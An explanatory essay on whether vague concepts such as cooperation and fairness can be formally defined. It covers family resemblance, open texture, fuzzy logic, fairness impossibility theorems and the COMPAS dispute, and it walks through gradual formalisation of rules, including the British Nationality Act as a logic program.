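The same process can give one word two meanings. In another of Kovařík's invented examples, people first speak of fairness in football and then in families. In business, someone who extends the football idea might call it fair to give a bonus to whoever sold most under the same rules, while someone who extends the family idea might call it fair to give the bonus to whoever needs it most.

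The argument can also be stated in terms of a concept's Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that sorts cases as the concept does. If that program is 10,000 bits long, no 100-bit definition can match the concept exactly. This is true by definition, so the argument depends on whether cooperation actually has high Kolmogorov complexity.

Suppose there are 20 kinds of case and each was settled by a coin toss. There are then 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible concepts, but only 1,023 programs shorter than ten bits, so the chance that any of these programs gets every case right is less than 1 in 1,000. If a definition may get up to two cases wrong, each program is close enough to 211 concepts, and the chance that at least one program is close enough could be as high as 21 percent. So even if a concept's history was pure chance, a short definition that is nearly right may still exist.

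### Does a messy history make a concept complicated?

Language did not develop at random. Thousands of walkers can wear an almost straight path across a field without a plan, because each of them wants the shortest way. Speakers may likewise have extended "cooperation" from case to case because the cases had something simple in common, such as mutual gain. The second step therefore doesn't follow from the first without an assumption about what guided the comparisons.

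Kovařík openly assumes that the concept of cooperation is mostly a product of how people use the word. He thinks that for many other words, such as "lightning", the concept came first and people then named it. One could test this by comparing languages with separate histories. If their speakers group nearly the same cases together as cooperation, the grouping is probably not accidental. Kovařík suggests that cultures may differ over queuing, or over how much help one owes distant relatives, but says he has not checked the research.

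He also treats the failure to agree on a definition so far as evidence that none exists. The strength of this evidence depends on how likely researchers would be to have agreed by now if a good definition existed. Someone who initially thinks existence and non-existence are equally likely should become 83 percent confident that there is no definition if they put that likelihood of agreement at 80 percent, but only 56 percent confident if they put it at 20 percent.

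The history of mathematics supports the lower figure. *Semantic indeterminacy, concept sharpening, and set theories* (Shapiro, 2025) points out that ancient mathematicians proved theorems about polyhedra long before anyone had rigorously defined one. Researchers may also fail to agree on a definition because they have found several good ones rather than none.

It is hard to prove that something doesn't exist, though sometimes it can be done. For example, a curve with ten peaks and troughs cannot be the graph of a polynomial of degree ten or less, because its slope must be zero at ten points, which is too many for such a polynomial. Nobody has a comparable graph of "cooperation", so a sceptic can do little except look for a counterexample to each definition as it is proposed. The hard cases described earlier, such as the mafia and the two people who never interact, are counterexamples to particular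 formulas and don't prove that every formula must fail.

### Family resemblance

Kovařík guessed, roughly correctly, that somebody had made his point better about 80 years earlier. In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein asks what board games, card games, ball games and the Olympic Games have in common. Many involve winning and losing, but a child who throws a ball at a wall and catches it neither wins nor loses. Chess and tennis take different kinds of skill, and ring-a-ring-a-roses takes hardly any. Wittgenstein finds no feature that all games share, only overlapping similarities, like those of build, eye colour and temperament in a family. He compares such a concept to a thread, which is strong because many fibres overlap, although no fibre runs its whole length.

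Wittgenstein considers the reply that all games share the property of having at least one feature from a long list. He dismisses this as playing with words. In terms of description length, the list is a valid definition, but a long one. Wittgenstein and Kovařík can therefore both accept that "game" or "cooperation" has an exact definition in this sense, while doubting that it has a short one.

The philosopher Bernard Suits took up the challenge in *The Grasshopper* (1978). He defined playing a game, roughly, as voluntarily trying to overcome unnecessary obstacles. A golfer, for example, could carry the ball to the hole but agrees to use clubs. Thomas Hurka found this definition entirely persuasive and called Wittgenstein lazy for not seriously attempting one. *On the Concept of a Game* (2011) replies that Suits's conditions are neither necessary nor sufficient. It is hard to say what obstacle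 children overcome in ring-a-ring-a-roses, and someone who climbs a mountain on foot instead of taking the cable car seems to meet the definition without playing a game. *A critique of Suits’s (alleged) counterexample to Wittgenstein’s position* adds that Wittgenstein opposed only the idea that every definition must state an essence, not definitions as such.

Wittgenstein accepts that people can draw a sharp boundary around a concept for a special purpose. People could use a pace as a measure of length before anyone fixed it at 75 centimetres, and fixing it helps only those who need the extra precision. He compares a vague concept to a blurred picture and an exact one to a sharp picture drawn to match it. If the original shows a red rectangle with blurred edges, several sharp rectangles will match it about equally well. If its colours merge without any outline, a circle or a heart would do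 just as well as a rectangle. He thought anyone looking for definitions in ethics or aesthetics is in this second position.

Kovařík is less pessimistic about defining cooperation. He ranks concepts by how exactly they can be defined, with prime numbers and Nash equilibrium at the exact end, human values towards the other end, and cooperation somewhere in the middle, along with intelligence and fairness. This seems about right, since people easily agree that neighbours who clear snow together are cooperating, but don't easily agree on whether a taxpayer who pays under threat is.

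### Open texture

Even an exact concept may not cover new cases. The philosopher Friedrich Waismann called this "open texture" in 1945. *Open Texture and Analyticity* (Shapiro and Roberts, 2019) defines a word as having open texture if there could be an object for which neither the word's established use nor any other fact determines whether the word applies. Waismann imagines a creature that looks and purrs like a cat but grows to a gigantic size, or comes back to life after dying. The established use of the word "cat" doesn't determine whether this creature is an extraordinary cat or a new species.

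Waismann distinguished open texture from vagueness. "Tall" is vague, but people can agree to call a man tall if he measures at least 1.835 metres. "Cat" has open texture, and nobody can close all its gaps this way because nobody knows in advance where they are. The word "mother" seemed to have no such gap until medicine made it possible for one woman to provide the egg, another to carry the child and a third to bring it up. Speakers can respond by deciding the case one way or the other, letting the word have several senses, or coining new terms such as "gestational mother".

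*Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* traces the idea to Wittgenstein's work and objects that Waismann does not properly separate questions of meaning from questions of knowledge. Someone who sees the giant creature may not know what it is, but open texture matters only if they could know everything about the creature and still have no answer to what it is.

The meaning of "cooperation", like that of "mother", leaves some cases undecided. We normally use the word for at least two parties who decide separately. If Ana plays the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of herself, the copy will do whatever she does, so it is unclear whether they are cooperating or one decision is being carried out twice.

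Many philosophers would exempt words like "gold", because scientists can settle the unusual cases by discovering what gold is made of. Shapiro and Roberts reply that how people classify things depends on what they want to do. Cooks group tomatoes with lettuce, while biologists group them with oranges. Cooperation seems to depend on purposes at least as much. A biologist trying to explain how a behaviour evolved and a court trying to protect customers have good reasons to define it differently.

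Courts have to draw such lines even when a rule's wording does not settle the case. Hart (1958), in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, discusses a rule that bans vehicles from a park. A car falls within the core of settled meaning of "vehicle", while roller skates, bicycles and toy cars fall in a penumbra of debatable cases. Hart writes that in these cases the classifier must make a decision "which is not dictated to him". The decision can still be reasonable, but its reasons cannot come from logic alone.

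Lon Fuller doubted that a rule's wording settles even the clear cases. He imagined people who want to put a working wartime truck on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. The truck is plainly a vehicle, but it isn't clear that a rule against vehicles in the park should exclude it. According to Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, Fuller used this example to insist that a rule's language alone could never determine a legal outcome. That seems too strong for ordinary cars, but it partly applies to cooperation. The two gangsters who keep quiet for each other are clearly cooperating, yet a law meant to encourage cooperation should exclude them.

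A player who defects in every round cannot claim to be cooperating just because the concept has borderline cases. Kovařík would treat someone who argued this way as uncooperative. He also tentatively suggests settling the definitions of terms used for AI before anyone benefits from their ambiguity and resists a clearer definition.

### Exact concepts near a vague one

Some of those who answered Kovařík thought he was looking for the wrong thing. In effect, they recommended what Carnap called explication, which means replacing a vague concept with a more exact one, instead of searching for the vague concept's own definition. When mathematicians met strange functions, such as ones that are continuous everywhere but have no slope anywhere, they built concepts that could handle them rather than discovering what "function" had meant all along.

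Shapiro describes the process for polyhedra, following the philosopher Imre Lakatos. Leonhard Euler noticed that if a solid has *V* corners, *E* edges and *F* faces, then *V* − *E* + *F* = 2. A cube gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. But a cube with a smaller cube-shaped hollow inside it has 16 corners, 24 edges and 12 faces, which gives 4. Some of Lakatos's characters declare that such a "monster" is not a proper polyhedron. Others restrict the theorem to simpler solids, look for a more general theorem that covers both kinds, or lose interest in the concept. Before such choices were made, nothing had determined whether the hollow cube was a polyhedron. Shapiro thinks that excluding the monsters and generalising the theorem both taught mathematicians a great deal about space.

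People who define cooperation have the same options. They can deny that the gangsters really cooperate, restrict a definition to games without outsiders, or add the outsiders to the formula. But they have nothing like Euler's equation, from which mathematicians learned which features of a solid were worth tracking.

A vague concept may also have several exact versions that conflict. People have long compared the sizes of collections by two principles: that a whole is larger than any of its parts, and that two collections are equal if their members can be paired off with none left over. The principles always agree for finite collections but can conflict for infinite ones. The even numbers are only part of the whole numbers, yet each whole number *n* can be paired with the even number 2*n*. Georg Cantor kept the second principle and gave up the first. Paolo Mancosu showed in 2009 that a consistent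 theory can instead keep the first and give up the second, though Shapiro finds it less elegant. Mathematicians use whichever notion suits the problem, and few expect to find the one true meaning of "same size".

Kovařík accepts that cooperation may be like size in this respect. The definition "playing a Pareto-better equilibrium" is short, exact and useful, and it counts two friends who meet at a restaurant as cooperating, whereas other sensible definitions do not. But the comparison makes cooperation look better defined than it is, because the two notions of size differ only for infinite collections, while the definitions of cooperation give different answers even for the one-shot prisoner's dilemma.

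A practical objection is that in psychology and the study of societies, replacing a vague concept with a similar exact one may oversimplify, and people who act on the exact one may do serious harm. For example, a poor definition of collusion could stop fishing crews from protecting their lake, while the same mistake with "polyhedron" would only spoil a theorem. *Cooperation as a Black Box* (2025) describes a related danger in systems of several AI agents, where designers use "cooperation" and "coordination" inconsistently and the concept loses more of its meaning when they turn it into code. Kovařík agreed that researchers should look for exact concepts, provided they remember that even many of them together may miss something important.

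Another possibility is that a good exact concept exists but takes too much computation to use. A game with 30 players and two actions each has more than a billion outcomes to compare, which may be one reason people rely on rougher concepts in daily life.

### Defining cooperation one setting at a time

Kovařík proposes defining cooperation in one setting first, then looking for a wider class of settings where the definition still makes formal sense and still captures the intended concept. Where it no longer does both, one writes another definition and continues. The exact definitions gradually cover more of the cases to which the vague concept applies.

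For example, one could start with the repeated prisoner's dilemma and define cooperation as playing a Pareto-better equilibrium. This definition extends well to the stag hunt, where hunting stag together is the better of two equilibria. It can also be applied to the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, but no outcome there counts as cooperation. To cover one-shot games, a second definition might count an outcome as cooperation if each player gets more than they could guarantee alone. Neither definition works for the two petrol stations that keep their prices high, because both leave out the drivers. That case needs a third definition that includes a term for outsiders.

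The result is a long definition made of short ones, much like the list that Wittgenstein dismissed. It is still useful, because a researcher who works in one setting needs only one entry. But open texture means that the list will never be complete, and each time it is extended, somebody must judge whether the formula still fits the ordinary concept. Somebody must also decide which setting a real situation belongs to. Two traders who might meet again, for example, could fall under either the one-shot definition or the repeated one.

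Kovařík warns of two errors. The first is to assume that a definition that is perfect in one setting also suits every other setting where it makes formal sense. He thinks this causes many pointless disagreements, since two people can defend different definitions that are each right for the cases they have in mind.

The second and more extreme error is to replace the original concept with the formula where this is inappropriate, and perhaps to forget that the original existed. His example is game theorists who are so used to Nash equilibrium that they think it would be smart to defect against an identical copy of oneself. In the running game, Ana and her copy will get 3 each if she cooperates and 1 each if she defects. The test for a Nash equilibrium doesn't fit this case, because Ana cannot change her choice alone when her copy always matches it. Some decision theorists would still defect,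 because Ana's choice does not cause the copy's choice, and their arguments don't depend on forgetting the original concept.

### Making vagueness formal

One could also keep the vagueness and describe it mathematically. In fuzzy logic, which Lotfi Zadeh developed from the 1960s, a statement can have any degree of truth from 0 to 1. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (Assadi and Inverardi, 2026) applies fuzzy logic to a rule for a care robot whose user asks it to open the curtains. The robot opens them if the user is dressed or highly distressed, and otherwise leaves them closed. Both "dressed" and "highly distressed" are matters of degree.

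To define "dressed", the user gives each kind of garment a score. In the example, a dress scores 1, sleepwear 0.8, bottoms such as trousers 0.5, tops 0.4, socks or a hat 0.1 and jewellery 0. Only the highest score within each kind counts, so a second pair of socks adds nothing. The robot adds up these scores and compares the sum with a threshold, here 0.8. Someone in a shirt and trousers scores 0.9 and counts as dressed, while someone in only a shirt scores 0.4 and counts as undressed.

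For distress, the robot measures heart rate, blood pressure and temperature, and takes the user's age into account. Each reading can be partly "medium" and partly "high". A set of rules assigns a distress level *Dᵢ* of 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8 to each combination, and each rule gets a weight *wᵢ*, equal to the lowest degree to which any of its conditions holds. The final score is the weighted average

*D*\* = Σᵢ *Dᵢwᵢ* / Σᵢ *wᵢ*.

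Suppose only two rules apply, one for medium distress with weight 0.55 and one for high distress with weight 0.45. The score is 0.5 × 0.55 + 0.8 × 0.45 = 0.635. Assadi and Inverardi treat anything above 0.6 as high distress, so the robot opens the curtains on an undressed user, even though the rule for medium distress has more weight. With a threshold of 0.65, the robot would leave them closed.

The robot must either open the curtains or not, so somebody still has to choose a cutoff. The method makes that choice visible and lets each user set their own standard of dress. But it requires many exact numbers that the vague word doesn't supply, such as 0.4 rather than 0.45 for a shirt. Small details of the calculation can also change the result. Assadi and Inverardi's algorithm adds up only distinct values, so a user who rated tops and bottoms at 0.5 each would be classed as undressed even when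 wearing both.

The mathematician Vetterlein, in *Vagueness*, criticises the practice of giving vague concepts the same kind of meaning as exact ones. He attributes vagueness to the variety of models that can fit one way of perceiving things. For example, a nurse can see at a glance that a patient is distressed without estimating a precise number, and several numerical models could fit her judgment equally well.

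Degrees of truth address vagueness but not open texture. If the user has wrapped herself in a blanket, the robot must determine whether a blanket counts as clothing before it can look up a score. Degrees are also of limited help when definitions of cooperation differ in what they measure. A score of 0.5 for the two gangsters would suggest that they half cooperate, when they cooperate fully with each other and not at all with the shopkeeper.

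## What is lost when a value statement is turned into a formula?

A value statement is an ordinary-language sentence that says what matters or how one should act, such as "respect autonomy" or "treat defendants fairly". It is usually harder to formalise than a word like "dressed", because people disagree about what it requires as well as where to put the threshold. Someone who replaces it with a formula can lose some of its possible meanings and its context. They may also pursue something easier to measure instead, or settle a conflict with another value without noticing. Fairness is a good example because its formal definitions are the best studied.

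### Four kinds of loss

"Equal opportunity" has several readings. A university might take it to mean that applicants with the same marks have the same chance of a place, or that equally talented children have the same chance of earning those marks, however poor their parents are. A program that compares admission rates among applicants with the same marks checks only the first reading, so a university could pass while admitting almost nobody from a poor family. The philosopher Richard Arneson distinguishes four readings of equal opportunity, some of which conflict. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) suggests that formulas comparing groups could express one or two of them at most.

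A formula can also leave out context. Under a US guideline on employment discrimination, a hiring test is suspect if a protected group's pass rate is below 80 percent of the most successful group's. If 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women pass, the ratio is 60 percent. In court, a low ratio is only the first step. The employer can reply that the test is related to the job and necessary for the business, and the other side can then try to show that the employer refused an equally effective test that discriminates less. Computer scientists turned the 80 percent threshold into a formal measure of bias, but Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) point out in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* that the threshold alone is not the legal concept. A program that applied only the threshold would treat a lifting test the same way for firefighters and accountants.

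Some US healthcare programs aim to give extra care to the patients who need it most. Many of them select the patients they predict will cost the most, using cost as a proxy for need because past costs are on record and needs are not. But a patient who has trouble getting to a doctor costs less than an equally sick patient who doesn't. Jacobs and Wallach describe a study by Obermeyer and colleagues of one such program, in which Black and white patients with similar predicted costs were not similarly healthy. Only 18 percent of the patients it selected were Black. Robot designers also use proxies, for example when they have a robot ask for assent as a way of respecting autonomy.

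Turning a value statement into a formula can settle a conflict between values without anyone deciding how to settle it. Selbst and colleagues list seven purposes of punishment: prevention, incapacitation, rehabilitation, deterrence, education, retribution and restoration. These often conflict. A year in prison stops a young burglar from breaking into houses for that year, but he may also lose the job that would have kept him out of trouble afterwards. If a judge sees a number only for the risk of reoffending, they may give incapacitation more weight and the other six purposes less.

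Formalising also has a benefit that software engineers have often reported. Van Lamsweerde writes in *Formal Specification* that putting requirements into a formal language raises many questions and exposes serious problems in the original text. Even a wrong specification can do this, and the improved informal text is often more important than the formal one. Van Lamsweerde also warns that formal terms mean nothing without a precise informal account of what they refer to. A rule about defendants who "reoffend" has no definite meaning until someone specifies whether the word covers arrests, convictions or undiscovered crimes. Similarly, anyone formalising "treat both groups equally" soon has to ask what should be equal.

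### Equal predictive value and equal error rates

Researchers proposed several answers for educational and employment tests in the 1960s and 1970s, and showed even then that the answers could not all hold at once, as Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, recount. The modern debate is mostly about tools that label defendants as having a high or low risk of reoffending. Four quantities describe how such a tool performs in a group:

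- The base rate, *p*, is the share of the group who reoffend.
- The predictive value, PPV, is the share of people labelled high risk who reoffend.
- The false positive rate, FPR, is the share of those who do not reoffend whom the tool labels high risk.
- The false negative rate, FNR, is the share of those who reoffend whom the tool labels low risk.

A tool has equal predictive value if its PPV is the same in both groups, and equal error rates if its FPR and FNR are each the same in both groups. Both criteria sound fair, because a judge wants "high risk" to mean the same thing whoever gets the label, and a defendant who won't reoffend wants the same chance of avoiding the label as anyone else who won't.

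Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed how the four quantities are connected. In a group of *N* people, *Np* reoffend, and the tool correctly labels *Np*(1 − FNR) of them high risk. For each correct high-risk label there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones, so the number of wrong ones is *Np*(1 − FNR)(1 − PPV)/PPV. Dividing by *N*(1 − *p*), the number of people who do not reoffend, gives

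FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

Suppose a tool has a positive predictive value of 0.8 and a false negative rate of 0.2 in two groups, with base rates of 50 percent in the first and 20 percent in the second. The false positive rate is then 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2 in the first group and 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.05 in the second.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend, labelled high risk | 400 | 160 |
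| Reoffend, labelled low risk | 100 | 40 |
| Do not reoffend, labelled high risk | 100 | 40 |
| Do not reoffend, labelled low risk | 400 | 760 |
| Predictive value | 80% | 80% |
| False negative rate | 20% | 20% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 5% |

A non-reoffender in group A is four times as likely to be labeled high risk as a non-reoffender in group B. To lower group A's false positive rate to 5 percent at the same predictive value, the tool would have to miss 80 percent of the group's reoffenders instead of 20 percent. One could instead make the tool worse for group B, by letting it wrongly label 20 percent of non-reoffenders there as high risk too. The error rates would then be equal, but a high-risk label would be right 80 percent of the time in group A and 50 percent of the time in group B.

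### What the impossibility result proves

The identity implies that if two groups have different base rates and the same predictive value, they cannot have the same rates of both types of error. For a tool that catches any reoffenders, the only exception is when it never wrongly labels anyone high risk. Even then, if the tool missed 20 percent of reoffenders in each group, its low-risk label would mean different things, since 17 percent of the people with that label would reoffend in group A but only 5 percent in group B.

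Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a version for probability scores that has no such exception. They considered three conditions. Scores must be calibrated, so that in each group 30 percent of the people with a score of 0.3 reoffend. The average score of reoffenders must be the same in both groups, and so must the average score of non-reoffenders.

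The proof is short. Let *y* be the average score of reoffenders and *x* the average score of non-reoffenders. Calibration makes each group's average score equal to its base rate, so *p* = *py* + (1 − *p*)*x*, which means that *p*(1 − *y*) = (1 − *p*)*x*. With a base rate of 50 percent, *x* must equal 1 − *y*. With a base rate of 20 percent, *x* must equal a quarter of 1 − *y*. Both can be true only if *x* is 0 and *y* is 1, so the three conditions are compatible only if prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal. The argument doesn't depend on how the scores are produced, so it also applies to a judge who estimates risk without a computer.

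The theorem does not determine which condition to give up, and Kleinberg and colleagues make no recommendation. It also leaves open how serious the conflict is in practice. They proved that a tool can come close to meeting all three conditions only if the base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect, but what counts as "nearly" depends on how much disparity people will accept. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) reports tests on 18 real datasets in which allowing small disparities yielded plenty of models that nearly satisfied the conflicting criteria. In the example above, error rates of 20 percent in both groups lead to predictive values of 80 and 50 percent. With the same error rates but base rates of 51 and 39 percent, the predictive values would be 81 and 72 percent, and some people might accept that gap.

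A difference in recorded base rates also doesn't prove that the groups behave differently. Suppose 40 percent of each group commit another crime, and the police catch three quarters of the offenders in one group and half in the other. The recorded base rates are then 30 and 20 percent, so the definitions conflict when applied to the recorded data, even though both groups reoffend at the same rate.

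### The COMPAS dispute

In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica accused COMPAS, a program that gives defendants a risk score from one to ten, of bias against Black people. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) summarises the figures, which come from 7,214 defendants in Broward County, Florida. Among those who did not reoffend within two years, COMPAS had labelled 44.9 percent of Black defendants high risk, compared with 23.5 percent of white defendants. Among those who did reoffend, it had labelled 47.7 percent of white defendants low risk, compared with 28.0 percent of Black defendants. COMPAS's developer, Northpointe, replied that Black and white defendants labelled high risk had reoffended at similar rates.

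Chouldechova put the recorded base rates at 51 percent for Black and 39 percent for white defendants. With ProPublica's error rates, the identity gives predictive values of about 63 and 59 percent, so both sides could be right about the numbers. Chouldechova also calculated that lowering the false positive rate for Black defendants to the white rate, while keeping predictive values equal, would make the tool miss about 70 percent of the Black defendants who reoffended. Chouldechova suggests that it may sometimes be better to let the predictive values differ, for example by setting a different cutoff for each group.

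*Fairness Is More Than Algorithms* (Han, Greenewald and Shah, 2025) complicates both sides' positions. It examined how soon people with the same COMPAS risk label were rearrested and found no racial disparity over short periods, but a detectable one in the low-risk group after about nine months. The choice of period in a definition such as "reoffends within two years" can therefore change the verdict. A researcher who stopped counting after six months could conclude that the label means the same for everyone, and miss a disparity that two years of data could reveal.

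*The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (Cofone and Khern-am-nuai, 2026) estimated the effect of race on the scores by comparing people who were otherwise similar. Black people's scores were 12 to 19 percent higher, depending on the method. This is compatible with Northpointe's reply if the police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, because a score that predicts arrests well will then be higher for them. The estimate assumes that the records contain every other relevant difference between the people compared.

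They also trained a model to label Black defendants and other defendants high risk at nearly the same rate. Its accuracy fell by 31 percent for Black defendants and 4.5 percent for the others. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai object to calling this drop the price of fairness, as many people would, because accuracy here means success at predicting arrests, which are a biased proxy for crimes. That is a good reason to distrust the figures, but they also say that no reliable data exist on who commits crimes, so it is hard to show that the adjusted model predicts crime any better.

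Adding more criteria would not settle the matter. Smola and Smola proved that if the data for two groups differ at all, a model can satisfy every criterion on any finite list and still violate another one. Each of their criteria compares the average of some quantity in the two groups. For example, if everyone in one group earns $50,000, while half of the other group earns $20,000 and the rest $80,000, the groups have the same average income but different shares of people earning under $30,000. Not every difference is unfair, so someone still has to decide which ones matter. *Aggregating Concepts of Fairness and Accuracy in Prediction Algorithms* (2025) uses the COMPAS data to illustrate how the overall verdict on a tool depends on the weights given to different measures of fairness and accuracy. Choosing weights doesn't remove the conflict, but publishing them lets others see how it was settled.

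### A formula as a measurement

Jacobs and Wallach think people should treat a formula for a social concept as a measurement, like a test of intelligence. Researchers can't observe intelligence, social status or the risk of reoffending directly, so they infer them from things they can observe and have to argue that the inference is sound. That argument has two parts, reliability and validity.

A measurement is reliable if it gives similar results when the thing measured has not changed. The UK's Universal Credit system measured some people's income unreliably. It added up the wages a person received in a one-month period starting from the date of their claim. Someone paid £1,000 on 30 March and again on 29 April could appear to earn £2,000 a month and lose benefits, while a colleague on the same salary who had applied on a different day would not.

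Validity is a matter of degree, and Jacobs and Wallach distinguish seven kinds. Their examples include "value-added" scores, which rate teachers by changes in their pupils' test results.

| Kind of validity | Question | Case |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Do the results look plausible? | An experienced teacher scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. |
| Content | Does the formula cover the whole concept and nothing else? | Arrest records include false arrests and omit unsolved crimes. |
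| Convergent | Does it agree with other good measures? | A teacher with excellent reviews from colleagues and parents got a low score. |
| Discriminant | Does it pick up something else by mistake? | Healthcare costs partly reflect access to doctors. |
| Predictive | Does it predict related things that are not in the formula? | Patients with similar predicted costs differed in health. |
| Hypothesis | Does it fit what researchers expect of the concept? | People of low status tend to have worse health, but students from rich families have low incomes and good health. |
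| Consequential | What happens when people use it? | Schools taught to the test. |

The same questions apply to definitions of cooperation. The index that multiplies correlation by performance lacks face validity, because two players who always cooperate score zero. Several of the questions resemble Carnap's criteria. Content validity is close to similarity, and predictive validity is close to fruitfulness. But Carnap had no criterion like consequential validity. He didn't need one for temperature, because redefining it doesn't change how warm a room is. Teachers, however, change their lessons when a formula determines their pay or their jobs.

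Measures of fairness need checking too. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) describes a study by Sariola and colleagues, who adjusted hiring data so that the groups had equal base rates. The result appeared fair by the usual measures, but they still found a disparity of about 10 percent when they measured it with data from audit studies. In these studies, researchers typically send employers matched applications that differ only in a trait such as the applicant's apparent race.

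Jacobs and Wallach call fairness an essentially contested concept, meaning that people understand it in several ways, which depend on context and sometimes conflict. Equal predictive value and equal error rates measure different things that people call fairness, so ProPublica and Northpointe were disagreeing about values. Jacobs and Wallach argue that presenting this as a technical dispute hides the choice from the people it affects most. Tests of validity can show whether a formula fits a particular understanding of fairness, but not that everyone should adopt that understanding.

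### The institution around the formula

Selbst and colleagues raise the more basic objection that fairness is a property of social and legal systems, such as courts, and that it is a mistake to ascribe it to a tool that a court uses. Judges decide whom to detain, and they often depart from the tool's recommendation. Suppose a tool wrongly labels 20 percent of non-reoffenders high risk in both groups. If the judge detains everyone with that label in group A but only half of them in group B, and nobody else, the judge detains 20 percent of non-reoffenders in group A and 10 percent in group B. The court's error rates then differ between the groups even though the tool's are equal.

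Much of the law also depends on reasons and procedures, which a comparison of outcomes leaves out. Firing someone because of their race is illegal, while firing the same person for stealing generally is not, although the outcome is the same. People also argue about what counts as discrimination and change their minds, and Selbst and colleagues think that a designer who fixes one answer in code, without an open process, takes sides. They add that a designer who starts with a tool and then tries to make it fair may never ask whether the court should use one at all.

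They do not reject mathematics, but they recommend that designers include at least one social element, such as the judge's response to the score, in the system they assess for fairness. Doing so would have revealed the problem with the two groups above. But it also requires a model of the judge, which can be wrong in all the ways a model of the defendant can. Without a formula for error rates, ProPublica could not have shown that the errors were so unequal.

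Penn and Patty (2026), in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, extend the model in another direction, to include the consequences of a decision and how people respond to them. The impossibility result takes base rates as given, but people may break a rule less often if the penalty is higher. Suppose 50 percent of drivers in one group speed and 20 percent in another, and that doubling the fine for the first group would bring its rate down to 20 percent. A camera system could then have equal predictive value and equal error rates for both groups, but a driver in the first group would pay twice as much for the same offence. Penn and Patty prove that under mild conditions, a designer who can adjust the penalties can always reconcile the two definitions, though sometimes only by attaching different consequences to the same decision for different groups. Some institutions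 already do this openly, for example by scaling fines to income. Whether it is fair depends on why the groups differ, and the equations do not include those reasons.

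## Can ordinary language be tightened step by step toward formal definitions?

A value statement can be turned into a formula gradually, rather than in one step as "fair" was in the definitions for risk scores. Lawyers, engineers and programmers use several kinds of writing between free prose and logic, each leaving less room for interpretation than the one before. An author who works through them in order can see what has to be decided at each stage.

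Arnold and Lieberman (2010), in *Embracing Ambiguity*, call a description formal if it has a unique and precise interpretation, so tightening a sentence is different from adding detail to it. A programmer's comments can be very detailed and still informal, while a design diagram in a standard notation can be formal and leave out nearly everything.

### From a house rule to a formula

Suppose a hotel has a robot that delivers things to rooms, and the manager tells its designers: "Do not disturb people without good reason."

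| Stage | What the sentence becomes | What the author has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Free prose | Do not disturb people without good reason. | Nothing yet |
| Drafting conventions | The robot must not disturb a guest unless it has a good reason. | Who has the duty, whom it protects, and whether it is a requirement or advice |
| Defined terms | "Disturb" means to knock at a guest's room. "Good reason" means a fire alarm or a guest's request. | What counts as disturbing and as a good reason |
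| Template | During [quiet hours], the robot must not [knock at a room] unless [the fire alarm is ringing or a guest has asked for a knock]. | When the rule applies |
| Controlled natural language | Knocking at a room at a time is forbidden if the time is in the quiet hours and it is not the case that the room is excused at the time. A room is excused at a time if the fire alarm is ringing at the time. A room is excused at a time if a guest of the room has requested a knock at the time. | Whose request counts |
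| Logic | Quiet(*t*) ∧ ¬Excused(*r*, *t*) → Forbidden(*r*, *t*), for every room *r* and time *t* | What to conclude when a fact is unknown |

Drafting conventions include naming who has the duty and keeping "must" for requirements, "should" for advice and "may" for permissions. Even this mild step loses something, because naming the "guest" as the person with the duty leaves out the cleaners.

The defined terms lose the most meaning. Under the definitions, a robot that hums loudly outside a door at midnight does not count as disturbing anyone, and a burst pipe does not count as a good reason to knock. The template also has a slot for the time, which the manager never mentioned, so the designers have to ask the manager.

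A controlled natural language is a restricted part of ordinary language in which each sentence has one fixed meaning. A well-known example is Attempto Controlled English, which researchers in Zurich have developed since the 1990s. In ordinary English, "A customer inserts a card with a code" could mean that the card carries a code or that the customer uses a code to insert it. In Attempto, "with a code" always modifies "inserts", so a writer who means that the card carries the code has to write "a card that has a code". A program can then translate the sentence into logic. But because the text looks like normal English, a reader who doesn't know the rules may misread it.

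The rule in the table follows the style of Logical English, a more recent language by Robert Kowalski and colleagues, in which "a room" introduces something new and "the room" refers back to it. Suppose Ana and Ben share a room, and Ana has asked for a knock at six while Ben wants to sleep. People could accept the template's "a guest has asked" without thinking about this case. In the controlled version, one guest's request is enough, so the knock wakes Ben too.

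If the robot loses its connection to the fire alarm, it can't prove that the room is excused or that it isn't. Under ordinary logic, the formula then doesn't determine whether the robot may knock. Many programs treat whatever they can't prove as false, so a robot running one would assume the room isn't excused and stay quiet, even during a fire.

### The British Nationality Act as a program

Kowalski had earlier helped to test how far a real legal text could go down this path. Sergot, Sadri and colleagues (1986), in *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program*, translated much of a 1981 law on British citizenship into rules for the programming language Prolog. Each rule has one conclusion and any number of conditions. The first section of the Act becomes, roughly:

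A person acquires British citizenship on a date
if the person was born in the UK on that date,
and the Act was in force by then,
and a parent of the person was a citizen or settled in the UK on that date.

The Act was a good choice to formalize because much of it defines who counts as a citizen, and few of its sections depended on other laws. Courts had also not yet interpreted it when the work began in 1983.

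Fariba Sadri, then a student, translated about 50 of the Act's 73 pages in two months without legal help. The team estimated that the complete Act needed about 500 rules, and ran about 150 of them on a microcomputer with 128 kilobytes of memory. When asked whether Peter was a citizen on a certain day, the program worked backwards from the conclusion to its conditions, prompted the user for missing facts, and showed on request which rule made each fact relevant. The team found less ambiguity than it had expected.

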